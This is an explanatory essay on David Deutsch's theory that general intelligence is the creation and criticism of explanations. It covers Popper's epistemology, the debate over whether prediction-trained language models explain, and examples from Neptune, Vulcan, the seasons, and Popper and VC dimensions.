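# Universal explainers and the theory that general intelligence is the creation and criticism of explanations

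## What the universal-explainer theory claims

The universal-explainer theory is an account of general intelligence by David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computation. Deutsch holds that people, unlike anything else known, can create any explanation that any system could create, given enough time and memory. He calls a system with this ability a universal explainer. On his account, general intelligence is this ability, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a computer program that has it.

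In this theory, an explanation is an account of what people observe in terms of what exists and how it works, and it usually involves things that nobody observes directly. Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, uses the night sky as an example. With the naked eye, people see a few thousand glowing dots and some hazy streaks. Astronomers explain that the dots are stars, spheres of hot gas millions of kilometres across and light years away. The dots don't look like that, so somebody had to guess it, and others had to look for errors in the guess. Deutsch takes this pattern from the philosopher Karl Popper. A mind makes a conjecture, which is a guess that does not follow logically from the observations, and then criticises it by trying to find errors through argument, comparison with rival guesses or experiment.

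Deutsch applies this to people in general, not only scientists. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) he argues that our distant ancestors were already doing it when they learned to make fire by watching one another. A learner who saw someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling had to guess what each action was for, because nobody can imitate a new and complicated routine without some idea of its purpose. Children learning a language have to guess in the same way. DYEL's short summary of the idea, *Universal explainers*, acknowledges that people differ in speed, memory and inclination. According to the theory, though, they could all eventually explain the same things.

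### Explaining a fact and predicting it

In the opening paragraphs of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch uses a weather forecast to show the difference between a prediction and an explanation. Forecasters may predict wind for tomorrow because an area of high pressure is close by, or because there is a hurricane further off. The prediction is the same in both cases, but people who know about the hurricane will take more precautions, since the explanation lets them judge how far to trust the forecast and work out consequences for their own street that the forecasters never mentioned.

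Someone who thinks prediction is enough could reply that the two causes also lead to different predictions about rain, gusts and the day after, so the forecast was just too short. Deutsch partly agrees, saying that for weather, a purely predictive source might satisfy us almost as well as a theory if its forecasts were complete and perfect. But he still ranks prediction below explanation, and to show why, he imagines that an alien visitor leaves us an "oracle" that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers describe a spaceship to it, and it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off. It cannot tell them how to prevent the explosion, and it could not have designed the ship. They can use it only if they already know what to ask. On this argument, the oracle would replace laboratories and test flights, but people would still have to devise theories.

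In principle, the engineers could get a spaceship from predictions alone by feeding the oracle one altered design after another until it predicted a safe flight. But there are too many possible designs to try, nearly all of them useless, and whoever narrows them down is using some idea of how spaceships work. So the oracle story gives good reason to think that predictions are not enough for a user who has nothing else. It does not settle what a machine would need inside it to predict so well.

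### From Popper to Deutsch

Popper held that scientific knowledge grows by guesses that scientists then try hard to refute. Surviving these tests never makes a guess certain, or even probable. This position is known as critical rationalism. Popper set out his theory of science in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, and restated it in a lecture at Peterhouse, Cambridge, in the summer of 1953. The lecture appeared in print in 1957 and, as *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, became the title essay of his 1963 book *Conjectures and Refutations*. The book applies the idea to politics and history, and also to aims and standards, which Popper thought grow by trial and error too. Deutsch later needed this last extension for his account of how an intelligent being comes by its goals.

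Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) combines Popper's theory of knowledge with quantum theory, the theory of computation and the theory of evolution. In the preface, Deutsch asks readers to take these deep theories seriously together, as explanations of the world and not merely as working tools. He summarizes the chapter on problem-solving as "Conjecture, criticism and refutation, but not induction." (Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones or to general laws.) In the opening chapter, he argues mainly against instrumentalism, the doctrine that a scientific theory is only an instrument for predicting the results of experiments. Deutsch thus contrasted explanation with prediction in physics before he applied the contrast to machines.

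Deutsch returned to the subject in a talk of July 2009, *A new way to explain explanation*, and then in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which has the fullest statement of the theory. Barnum's (2012) review of the book describes its theme as the universality and unlimited problem-solving power of reason in search of explanations. The book also contains the diagnosis of artificial intelligence that he made famous a year later. As quoted in *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch wrote that an unsolved philosophical problem had kept the field from making any progress, though he expected people to build thinking machines one day.

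Barnum admired the book but found its rejection of induction "deeply problematic" if it means that evidence can never make a scientific law more probable. He referred readers to the Bayesians, who assign probabilities to theories and revise them as evidence comes in. If the Bayesians are right, a machine that revises probabilities is doing at least part of what a scientist does. Deutsch answers in the 2019 essay that Bayesian updating can choose among guesses or fine-tune them but cannot come up with a new one.

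### "Creative Blocks"

Deutsch's essay *Creative Blocks* appeared in the online magazine Aeon in 2012, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version. Deutsch claims in it that AGI must be possible and that the attempt to build it had made no progress at all in sixty years. These two claims have framed discussion of his views ever since.

The argument that artificial general intelligence is possible rests on computational universality, the ability of one machine, suitably programmed, to carry out any computation that any other machine can. Deutsch takes it to be a fact about physics that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate in arbitrarily fine detail anything the laws of physics require an object to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does. The philosopher John Searle had objected that people once compared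 the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and that the computer was just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a friendly critique of Deutsch's essay, argues more simply that if the brain does it, it seems natural that a machine could. Both arguments conclude that a suitable program exists, but neither shows how to write it.

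Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was better placed to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) than Alan Turing had been in 1950. He argued that the field lacked a theory of how minds create explanations and relied instead on a false one, in which an AGI is a device that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He compared this to treating infectious disease by balancing the bodily humours. Deutsch concluded that solving the problem would take philosophy, rather than computer science or neurophysiology.

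In the full essay, Deutsch argues that ordinary programming could not help. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the argument at length. A programmer normally begins with a specification of acceptable outputs. Suppose the program must produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. A programmer who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them, so the program's output would not be new. Without such a list there is no specification, and the whole task is to find the algorithm that creates explanations.

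One participant saw no difficulty here, because a program could generate hypotheses at random, derive their consequences and check them against the data. It would be slow, but speeding it up would be an engineering problem. Another compared this to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves, which is the right kind of method but one that nobody could ever run. The first insisted that "creativity is just search", which the second thought was true but as unhelpful as saying that dark matter is just physics. The first participant's objection somewhat weakens Deutsch's argument, since a programmer can specify a test for an explanation without specifying the explanation. But consistency with the data is a weak test, because endlessly many worthless hypotheses pass it, and neither participant could say how to find the good ones in a reasonable time.

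Deutsch thought that programming general intelligence might require only one more idea. He argued that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the rather small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A reader in the same thread pointed out that intelligence might need four components, three of which chimpanzees already have. The fourth would then be small, but useless to a programmer who lacked the other three. Deutsch could reply that the shared components are things like memory and perception, which engineers know how to supply, but the DNA does not establish that.

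The charge of "no progress" also depends on the meaning of AGI. Many researchers use the term for a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which a program can approach by degrees. But if AGI means a universal explainer, and nothing can be partly universal, then a program may improve at every known task without getting closer to AGI. Deutsch accepts this: *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists among his points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. A program would therefore refute his 2012 verdict by creating explanations, not just by being strong, since he was not forecasting that programs would stay weak.

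### The prediction view and language models

The main rival account, here called the prediction view, is that intelligence consists in predicting or compressing data well and acting on the predictions. An essay in Glass Bead critical of this view traces it from early designs for a learning machine, based on the ideas of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, to Ray Solomonoff, who gave a mathematical recipe for weighing all computable hypotheses by their simplicity and their fit to the data. Deutsch's best-known example against the view is the calendar. He had seen the year begin with "19" on thousands of days, yet he was not surprised when it began with "20", although naive extrapolation would have predicted another "19". The LessWrong readers answered that nobody learns about dates from past dates alone. People also learn arithmetic, language and what a year is, and a predictor with all this data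 would also expect 2000. One reader sympathetic to Deutsch objected that the amount of data doesn't matter if the process behind it changes, since reading the calendar every second would not have helped. That is correct about more of the same data, but the other readers meant data of other kinds.

In 2012 this was largely an argument about principles. Language models, the programs behind present-day chatbots, have given it something to be about, since their training begins with prediction and little else. A developer takes a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and a huge body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token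 that does come next. The measure of error, called the loss, is

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the network gave to that token after seeing the earlier ones. If the network gave the actual token a probability of one half, that token contributes about 0.69 to the sum. A probability of one in a hundred contributes about 4.6, and certainty contributes nothing. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about hurricanes. What the network acquires of these, it acquires because they lower the loss.

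A network at this stage continues text but does not dependably answer questions. Developers next fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to requests, usually with the same loss. They then use reinforcement learning, which replaces the loss with a score. The model writes whole answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The evaluator is a scoring procedure that people have usually fixed in advance. It may be another network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better, or a simple check on whether code runs or a sum is correct. Developers can also let the finished model use extra computation when it answers. It either writes out a long series of steps before its final answer, or produces many answers from which a selection procedure picks one.

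After reinforcement learning, a language model's most probable output is the kind that scored well in training, which need not be the most likely continuation of any text on the internet. Dismissing it as a predictor of the next word is therefore too quick. For Deutsch, though, this is hardly an improvement, because a machine shaped by rewards to meet somebody else's standard is close to what he complained about in 2012.

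### What a defender of the theory has to show

Saying that explanations come from guessing doesn't explain much. Useless guesses vastly outnumber promising ones, yet people seem to find the promising ones far more often than chance would allow. A defender of Deutsch needs to explain how they do this without relying on induction, even under another name.

Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. Successful prediction cannot be his only test, because he ranks explanation above prediction.

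The theory's boldest claim is that people are universal explainers. This needs its own argument, because computational universality is not enough. Any laptop is a universal computer, but that does not enable it to produce theories of gravity. It is also not obvious that all people are universal explainers. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether adults who struggle with simple tasks could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory fails if they could not. Deutsch attributed such failures to the mind's software rather than its hardware.

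Learning to predict might also produce explanations. A network trained to predict everything people write about hurricanes might lower its loss by memorising phrases or by learning to represent how hurricanes work. Deutsch's oracle argument does not rule out the second outcome, because it concerns what predictions are worth to the people who receive them. Whether a system can learn to predict that well without acquiring explanations is partly an empirical question.

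## How guessing and criticism are said to create knowledge

Popper condensed his account of how knowledge grows into a formula, which he presented in a 1966 lecture. Popper (1972), in *Objective Knowledge*, writes it as

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Here P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory that might solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from that theory, and P₂ is the new problem this attempt reveals. The investigator starts with something that needs explaining rather than with observations. An observation matters only because it bears on a problem.

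### The four steps

A problem arises when people's expectations clash with one another or with something they have seen. This step turns existing knowledge into a question. It fails if nobody notices the clash or if the clash comes from a measurement error. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers' expectations about Uranus clashed with what they saw. They had used Newton's theory of gravitation to calculate its orbit, allowing for the pull of every known planet, but over the years Uranus strayed further and further from that orbit.

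Investigators then use the problem and whatever else they know to propose one or more tentative theories. More than one theory could explain why Uranus strayed. Newton's law might have been slightly wrong at great distances from the Sun, or an unseen planet might have been pulling Uranus off course. This step fails when nobody thinks of anything good, and can go wrong when everyone fixes on a single idea. Popper therefore recommends proposing many theories if possible. He gives a longer version of the formula in which each theory is criticized separately and leads to its own new problem.

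In the third step, critics challenge a tentative theory in any way they can. The theory may survive, or people may repair or abandon it. Popper writes "attempted" in brackets before "error-elimination" because the attempt may fail. Critics can miss the test that would expose a false theory, or reject a true one because of a mistaken criticism. Criticisms are guesses too, and others can criticise them in turn.

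The process usually ends with one or more new problems. Popper judges a science's progress by how much deeper and less expected its new problems are than the old ones. If the new problem is the old one restated, the theory has only shifted the difficulty, and he sometimes counts this as a decisive objection. For example, if someone had said that Uranus strays because it is in its nature to stray, astronomers would have had to ask why it has that nature, which was their original question.

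### Criticism without experiment

Most guesses never reach an experiment, because people find something wrong with them first. For Popper, the decisive point is always how well a theory solves its problem, and a critic can often judge that without an experiment. For example, an unseen moon, even if it existed, would not have explained why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, because a moon would have made the planet wobble quickly back and forth, whereas the discrepancy built up over decades.

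A theory may also contradict itself. Galileo argued this way against the belief that heavier bodies fall faster. If someone ties a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should fall faster.

Sometimes two theories conflict. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, but Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) rules out any influence faster than light. The conflict made Newton's theory a problem for Einstein apart from any measurement, but it did not settle which theory had to change.

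Another way to criticize a theory is to propose a better rival. Scientists may keep using a theory with known defects while they have no alternative, and drop it when somebody proposes one without those defects. Judging whether a rival is better requires a standard, and Deutsch's is that a good explanation is hard to vary.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently pursued the guess that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers normally calculated the pull of a planet whose position they knew, but Le Verrier and Adams worked backwards from the errors in Uranus's predicted positions to where another planet would have to be. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted place. Both men had put the planet about 20 per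 cent too far from the Sun, so the successful prediction rested partly on a false assumption.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round the Sun. According to Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets should move it about 532 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The observed figure is about 575, so roughly 43 arcseconds are unexplained. Le Verrier guessed, as before, that unseen matter was responsible, this time orbiting the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting, and decades of searching during solar eclipses turned up nothing large enough to explain the discrepancy.

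Einstein solved the problem in 1915 with a different theory of gravity, general relativity. In this theory, the perihelion of a planet that orbits alone around a star still advances on each orbit by the angle

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the star, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no quantity left to adjust, since astronomers and physicists had measured all of these for other purposes. Le Verrier, by contrast, could choose the mass and orbit of Vulcan to suit.

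This was a large advance by Popper's measure of progress. The old problem was a tiny error in the predicted orbit of one planet. Within two years, Einstein was asking how the universe as a whole could be static, since his equations seemed to rule this out unless he added a term.

### Which assumption is wrong?

Astronomers could not tell from a failed prediction alone where the mistake lay. They had derived the prediction from Newton's theory together with many other assumptions, about the number of planets, their masses and the accuracy of the telescopes. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the reasoning runs:

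(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

O is false

Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false

When a prediction fails, logic shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge in 1951. Astronomers' predictions for Uranus failed because they wrongly assumed they knew all the planets, while their predictions for Mercury failed because Newton's theory was wrong. Nobody could have known in 1859 that the two cases differed, and Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, was as reasonable a guess as Neptune had been.

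This is a serious difficulty for Popper, because if scientists can always blame some other assumption, they never have to give up a theory, and criticism seems to lose its force. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he replies with a rule of method: scientists may rescue a theory with a new assumption only if the assumption makes the whole system easier to test. Neptune and Vulcan both satisfied this rule because astronomers could look for them, but an undetectable Vulcan would have broken it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper no longer counts a theory as scientific once untestable ad hoc hypotheses have shielded it permanently.

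Popper also granted Duhem that scientists test whole systems, never isolated hypotheses. But if two systems differ in only one hypothesis, and a test refutes one system while the other passes, scientists have fair grounds for blaming the refuted system's version of that hypothesis. For example, in 1915 they could keep the same planets, masses and telescopes and change only the theory of gravity.

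These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot to judgement, such as when to stop looking for Vulcan. For 56 years astronomers kept Newton's theory despite the trouble with Mercury, and they were probably right to, because nobody had a good alternative. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which fitted Mercury but turned out not to fit the Moon. Deciding what to blame is therefore a conjecture too, and anyone who wants to program Popper's cycle would need a way to guess where an error lies as well as a way to guess theories.

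### The comparison with evolution

Popper thought that animals and plants had gone through a similar cycle long before there were scientists. Popper (1968) claims a close analogy between the growth of knowledge and evolution in a later lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. His example in *Objective Knowledge* is a species whose problem is to reproduce. If it succeeds, parents and offspring may start to suffocate one another, which is a new problem. The species may then evolve a way to scatter its young, or the organisms may form a common economy. Popper suggests that the first many-celled organisms may have arisen like this.

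In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly proposed that people gain knowledge, including through creative thought, by "blind variation and selective retention". They try out many thoughts without knowing which will work, and keep the ones that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell did not cite Darwin and did not need to, because the philosopher Alexander Bain had published an account of invention by trial and error in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*.

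Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. Dean Simonton, the theory's most prolific advocate since the 1980s, now says that he made matters worse by treating blind variation as random and calling the theory Darwinian. He also switched from single thoughts to finished works, and predicted that a creator's ratio of successes to attempts would not depend on how much the creator produced. Later studies challenged this. In his current version, each idea has three values between 0 and 1: the probability p that the person thinks of it at once, its eventual usefulness u, and the person's advance knowledge v of that usefulness. He then defines

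creativity: c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness: s = p × u × v

An idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. A mathematician who applies the formula for quadratic equations knows that it will work, so p, u and v are all 1, sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0. If an idea is unlikely (p = 0.1) but proves very useful (u = 0.9), and the person had an informed hunch about it (v = 0.5), its creativity is about 0.41. Blindness does not require chance. Someone who searches a field square by square follows a strict plan but is still blind, because they don't know which square holds the prize.

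Simonton acknowledges that the theory now looks true by definition, because the formula for creativity already contains the factor (1 − v), so a highly creative idea has to be fairly blind. He replies that the theory still predicts that people will produce many useless variants, that their ideas will not improve steadily, and that they will sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. He finds both useless variants and returns to earlier ideas in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He says the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually had their best idea first. He grants that single cases can only illustrate the theory, and he calls for a large, representative sample of documented episodes. The evidence so far therefore gives the theory only modest support.

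Deutsch accepts the comparison with evolution but distinguishes the knowledge in genes from explanatory knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he counts genes as containing knowledge, since a bird's genes hold the information for building a wing that works. But this knowledge explains nothing, and it seldom works far from the conditions in which it evolved. Explanatory knowledge can apply much more widely. Newton tested his theory on known bodies, and it later led astronomers to Neptune, which nobody had recognised as a planet. People can also drop a bad theory without much harm to themselves, while a harmful mutation can kill an organism or keep it from reproducing.

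### Whether guesses are blind

Many critics reply that human guesses are not blind. Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, but Le Verrier used a well-tested theory and years of training to choose a guess that might solve his problem. Kronfeldner (2010) examines this objection in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* and rejects three ways of reconciling guided guesses with blind variation.

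Some defenders say that Le Verrier's guidance came from earlier blind trials, so his training was itself a product of variation and selection. Kronfeldner objects that this makes the claim trivial. The objection seems right, because "blind" then means little more than that people once knew less than they do now.

Others answer that biological variation is also constrained. Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, agree that rules of thumb direct much of our guessing, but compare them to the existing structures that limit what a species can evolve next. Kronfeldner considers this reply conceptually confused, because a good rule of thumb makes useful guesses more likely, while a constraint on mutations makes some impossible without making the useful ones more likely.

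The remaining reply is that an unconscious, chaotic process underlies our orderly conscious thoughts. Kronfeldner finds no adequate evidence for this.

Simonton's better answer is that blindness comes in degrees. With p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5, creativity and sightedness are both 0.25, so the idea is partly guided and partly blind. His historical example is James Watson, who was trying to find how the four bases of DNA fit together inside the double helix. Watson knew that one of four arrangements had to be right but not which, so his advance knowledge of each was about one quarter.

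Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides disagree about whether to describe the facts in Darwinian terms, not about the facts. If so, the disagreement matters little to Deutsch's theory. He accepts that people, unlike mutations, can construct conjectures for a purpose. His theory requires only that whatever guides a conjecture does not already contain the answer. Le Verrier's training led him to predict an unseen planet twice, and he was right once. Popper adds that scientists act on guesses about which lines of research will be fruitful, so this guidance is also open to criticism. This helps explain why people find promising ideas more often than they would by chance. But it also means that past success helps people choose among future guesses, which a defender of induction will want to call induction.

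### Imitation and language

Deutsch believes this kind of guessing begins in early childhood. In his fire-making example, the person cutting the groove may also shift their grip, scratch an ear and look up at the sky, and the learner has to guess which movements matter. Deutsch notes that most such guesses are wrong at first, so the learner also needs a way to correct them.

A child who hears "dog" while an adult points at one could take the word to mean that particular dog, any animal, or fur, and can find out from other people's reactions whether the guess was wrong. Children's mistakes seem to support Deutsch's account. English-speaking children say "goed" and "mouses", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults, as if they had guessed a rule and not yet found its exceptions. But in 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple neural network on pairs of English verb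 forms, and it went through a phase of similar mistakes, so such errors do not prove that a child has guessed an explanation. Deutsch's case is stronger for meaning, since a learner can form past tenses correctly without understanding what anyone is talking about.

On Deutsch's account, apes do not create explanations, so he has to explain how they imitate one another. He calls this imitation "aping" and attributes it to inborn mechanisms that can copy only fairly simple behaviour. In the Oxford Martin School's version of the 2012 essay, he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for.

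An experiment that Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten published in 2005 complicates this picture. They showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent, making it clear that these actions were pointless, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out and the children tended to copy them. In this case, the children seemed to copy without understanding. A defender of Deutsch can say that the children had guessed, for instance, that the adult was showing them the proper way to open the box. That is plausible, but if copying and omitting an action can both count as signs of a guess, such observations cannot test his claim.

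Deutsch also uses imitation to explain how the ability to create explanations could have evolved. For hundreds of thousands of years people's tools and customs hardly changed, so almost nobody can have gained an advantage from inventing things. But people did benefit from learning their group's existing skills. The argument depends on the assumption that this learning already took conjecture and criticism. If it did, evolution could have favoured creativity long before anyone used it to innovate.

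### The missing program

Popper's formula includes a tentative theory but no method for producing one. Velthoven and Marcus (2024) defend Popper and Deutsch in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, and write that a new theory may come from a guess, a hunch or a creative impulse.

Popper was not much interested in filling this gap. He argued in the 1968 lecture that we learn more about research by studying theories, and the arguments for and against them, than by studying the behaviour or psychology of researchers. A programmer needs to know about the process that Popper set aside, though his advice may be good for a philosopher of science.

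Simonton lists 19 processes that psychologists have proposed to explain how people come up with new ideas, from analogy and systematic search to daydreaming, and says that none of them works all the time. Some, such as "insight" and "intuition", are names for having a new idea rather than explanations of how it happens. Some computer programs generate variants and select among them, but people usually decide in advance how to score the results.

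In his 2019 essay, Deutsch considers whether programmers could do without a theory of creativity by letting general intelligence evolve among ape-like programs in a simulated world. He objects that nobody knows how to do this without causing vast suffering. So he still needs the theory, which he admits he doesn't have. In the 2012 essay, he says that clearing away the misconceptions about knowledge "will not, by itself, provide the answer". In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he gives a test of understanding: "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it." Nobody has yet written a program that creates explanations as people do, so by this test nobody, including Deutsch, understands how people come up with conjectures.

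## What makes one explanation better than another

Critics can find fault with almost any guess, so they need a way to tell which of two imperfect guesses is better. Deutsch judges an explanation by how hard it is to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain, and he illustrates this with two explanations of the seasons.

### Persephone and the tilted Earth

In the Greek myth, as Deutsch retells it in *The Beginning of Infinity*, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release. Under the contract, Persephone has to marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. While Persephone is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world cold and barren.

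The Persephone myth counts as an explanation because it makes a claim about unseen things that cause winter. But a storyteller could replace almost every part of it. In Deutsch's alternative version, Persephone escaped, and she returns each spring to take revenge on Hades by filling the underworld with cool air, which drives hot air up to the surface and causes summer. This version fits the same observations, although it is nearly the opposite of the original. In a Norse myth, the weather is warm whenever Freyr, the god of spring, is winning his war against cold and darkness. That accounts for unpredictable weather slightly better than the Greek myth does, and for the regular calendar slightly worse. Once the replaceable parts are removed, all that remains of either myth is the claim that the gods did it.

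The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis leans about 23.4° from the upright, relative to the plane of its orbit, and points in the same direction all year. Each hemisphere therefore leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. The height of the Sun above the horizon at noon is

noon height = 90° − |latitude − δ|

where δ is the latitude at which the noon Sun is directly overhead. Southern latitudes count as negative, and δ swings from +23.4° in June to −23.4° in December. At 50° north, the latitude of Prague, the noon Sun is 63.4° high in June and 16.6° high in December. The sunlight that falls on each square metre of flat ground is proportional to the sine of this angle, so at noon in June it is about three times as strong as in December, ignoring the atmosphere.

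Changes to the two explanations have very different results:

| Detail | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage contract | Escape and yearly revenge | Winter still comes once a year |
| Magic seed | An oath or a curse | Persephone still returns once a year |
| Demeter | Another god with power over the weather | The world still turns cold |
| Sun | Moon | The Moon's position in the sky does not repeat yearly, and moonlight barely warms the ground |
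| Axis with a fixed direction | Axis that always leans towards the Sun | One hemisphere has permanent summer |
| Tilt of 23.4° | Tilt of 40° | The noon heights come out wrong |

Somebody could adjust the angle in the tilt theory, but anyone with a stick and a ruler can check the new value by measuring a noon shadow. The Greeks had no such check on Demeter's mood, because their only evidence of it was winter itself. The tilt theory also relies on knowledge from outside the subject of seasons, such as the fact that a surface facing a fire heats up more than one turned away from it.

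### Why testing does not rescue the myth

The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter's sadness chills the world is testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which a visit to Australia in January would refute. Deutsch denies that being testable makes the myth a better explanation. In his 2009 talk, he points out that the Greeks could have answered that Demeter drives the warmth away from her into the other hemisphere. Equally slight changes would accommodate seasons that happened once a week or not at all. Popper's rule against saving a theory with changes that make it no easier to test would exclude some of these, but it would not stop someone from replacing the myth with another that is just as testable. A prophet who names a new date for the end of the world after each failed prediction does the same, and learns nothing from the failures.

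If the tilt theory had failed the same test, its defenders would have had nowhere to go, because no small change makes a tilted axis produce summer in both hemispheres at once. They would have needed a different idea, such as that winter comes when the Earth is further from the Sun. This idea is also hard to vary, and it implies that winter comes everywhere at the same time. A voyage to Australia would therefore be worthwhile for someone choosing between tilt and distance. (The distance theory is false. The Earth is about 3 per cent closer to the Sun in early January than in early July.)

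Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that a crucial experimental test requires at least two good explanations of the same thing. If a theory has no good rival, according to Deutsch, an experiment can only make it problematic, not refute it, as Mercury's orbit did to Newton's theory of gravity until 1915.

### Reach

An explanation has reach if it solves problems beyond those it was created to solve. The tilt theory began as an explanation of why the Sun's height changes through the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat, it also explained the seasons.

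Deutsch asks his readers to imagine that they are Aristarchus of Samos, who argued in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that they have just thought of the tilt theory. Aristarchus knows of nowhere south of Ethiopia or north of Shetland. But he can work out from the geometry that the seasons are reversed far to the south, that places in between hardly have any, and that in the far north the midsummer Sun never sets. With a tilt of 23.4°, this last region begins at latitude 90° − 23.4° = 66.6°. (Deutsch has him predict days and nights of six months only a little beyond Shetland, but they occur only at the pole.)

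Suppose Aristarchus finds all this absurd and says instead that the tilt causes the seasons in the known world, while everywhere else they simply come on the same dates as in Greece. This fits all his evidence and is just as testable. But if a tilt towards the Sun does not bring summer in the south, he no longer has any reason to think it does so in Greece, and he is left with a rule of thumb about dates. Deutsch concludes that the content of an explanation determines its reach, without an added assumption that unseen places resemble familiar ones. People expect gravity to work the same way on Mars as on Earth without expecting maps of the two planets to look alike.

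A rule of thumb can have reach too, but its users cannot tell how far it extends. Someone who has watched many cups-and-balls tricks can predict that the cups will be empty, but unless they know how the trick works, they cannot tell whether the conjurer could do it with lighted candles.

The argument shows that the restricted theory is a worse explanation than the original, but not that it is false. Deutsch accepts this distinction. A theory's truth does not change, but how good it is depends on what else people know at the time, and he allows that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one.

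### Popper's measures and the VC dimension

Popper proposed ways to compare how falsifiable theories are. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares his methods with a measure of flexibility that Vapnik helped invent for machine learning.

By one of Popper's measures, theory A is more falsifiable than theory B if every observation that would refute B would also refute A, and some other observations would refute only A. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" is more falsifiable than "all planets move in ellipses", because planets are only some of the heavenly bodies and a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Deutsch also judges a theory by the reasons it provides for its predictions. A prophet who announces that the Sun will go out next Tuesday runs a great risk of being refuted, but has a bad explanation or none.

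Popper's other measure is a theory's dimension. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations of a given kind could refute it, but some set of d + 1 could. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension looks similar, but it applies to a set of hypotheses that sort points into two classes. It is the largest n for which there is some arrangement of n points where every way of labeling the points plus or minus fits a hypothesis in the set. For straight lines in a plane, the VC dimension is 3. With four points, some labelings can fail. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

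The Popper dimension of the same lines is only 2, because no line can separate the pluses from the minus when three points in a row are labelled plus, minus, plus. In a space of d dimensions, where flat surfaces replace lines, the VC dimension is d + 1, while the Popper dimension stays at 2.

Statisticians use the VC dimension to guarantee accuracy. In one standard form, if h is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent

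error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √([h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80] / n)

Suppose someone wants to tell men from women by weight, height and waist size, using a flat surface to separate the two groups. Here h is 4. With 10,000 people, the square root is about 0.065, so the error on new people should be at most 6.5 percentage points higher than on the sample. With 100 people, the square root is 0.49, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

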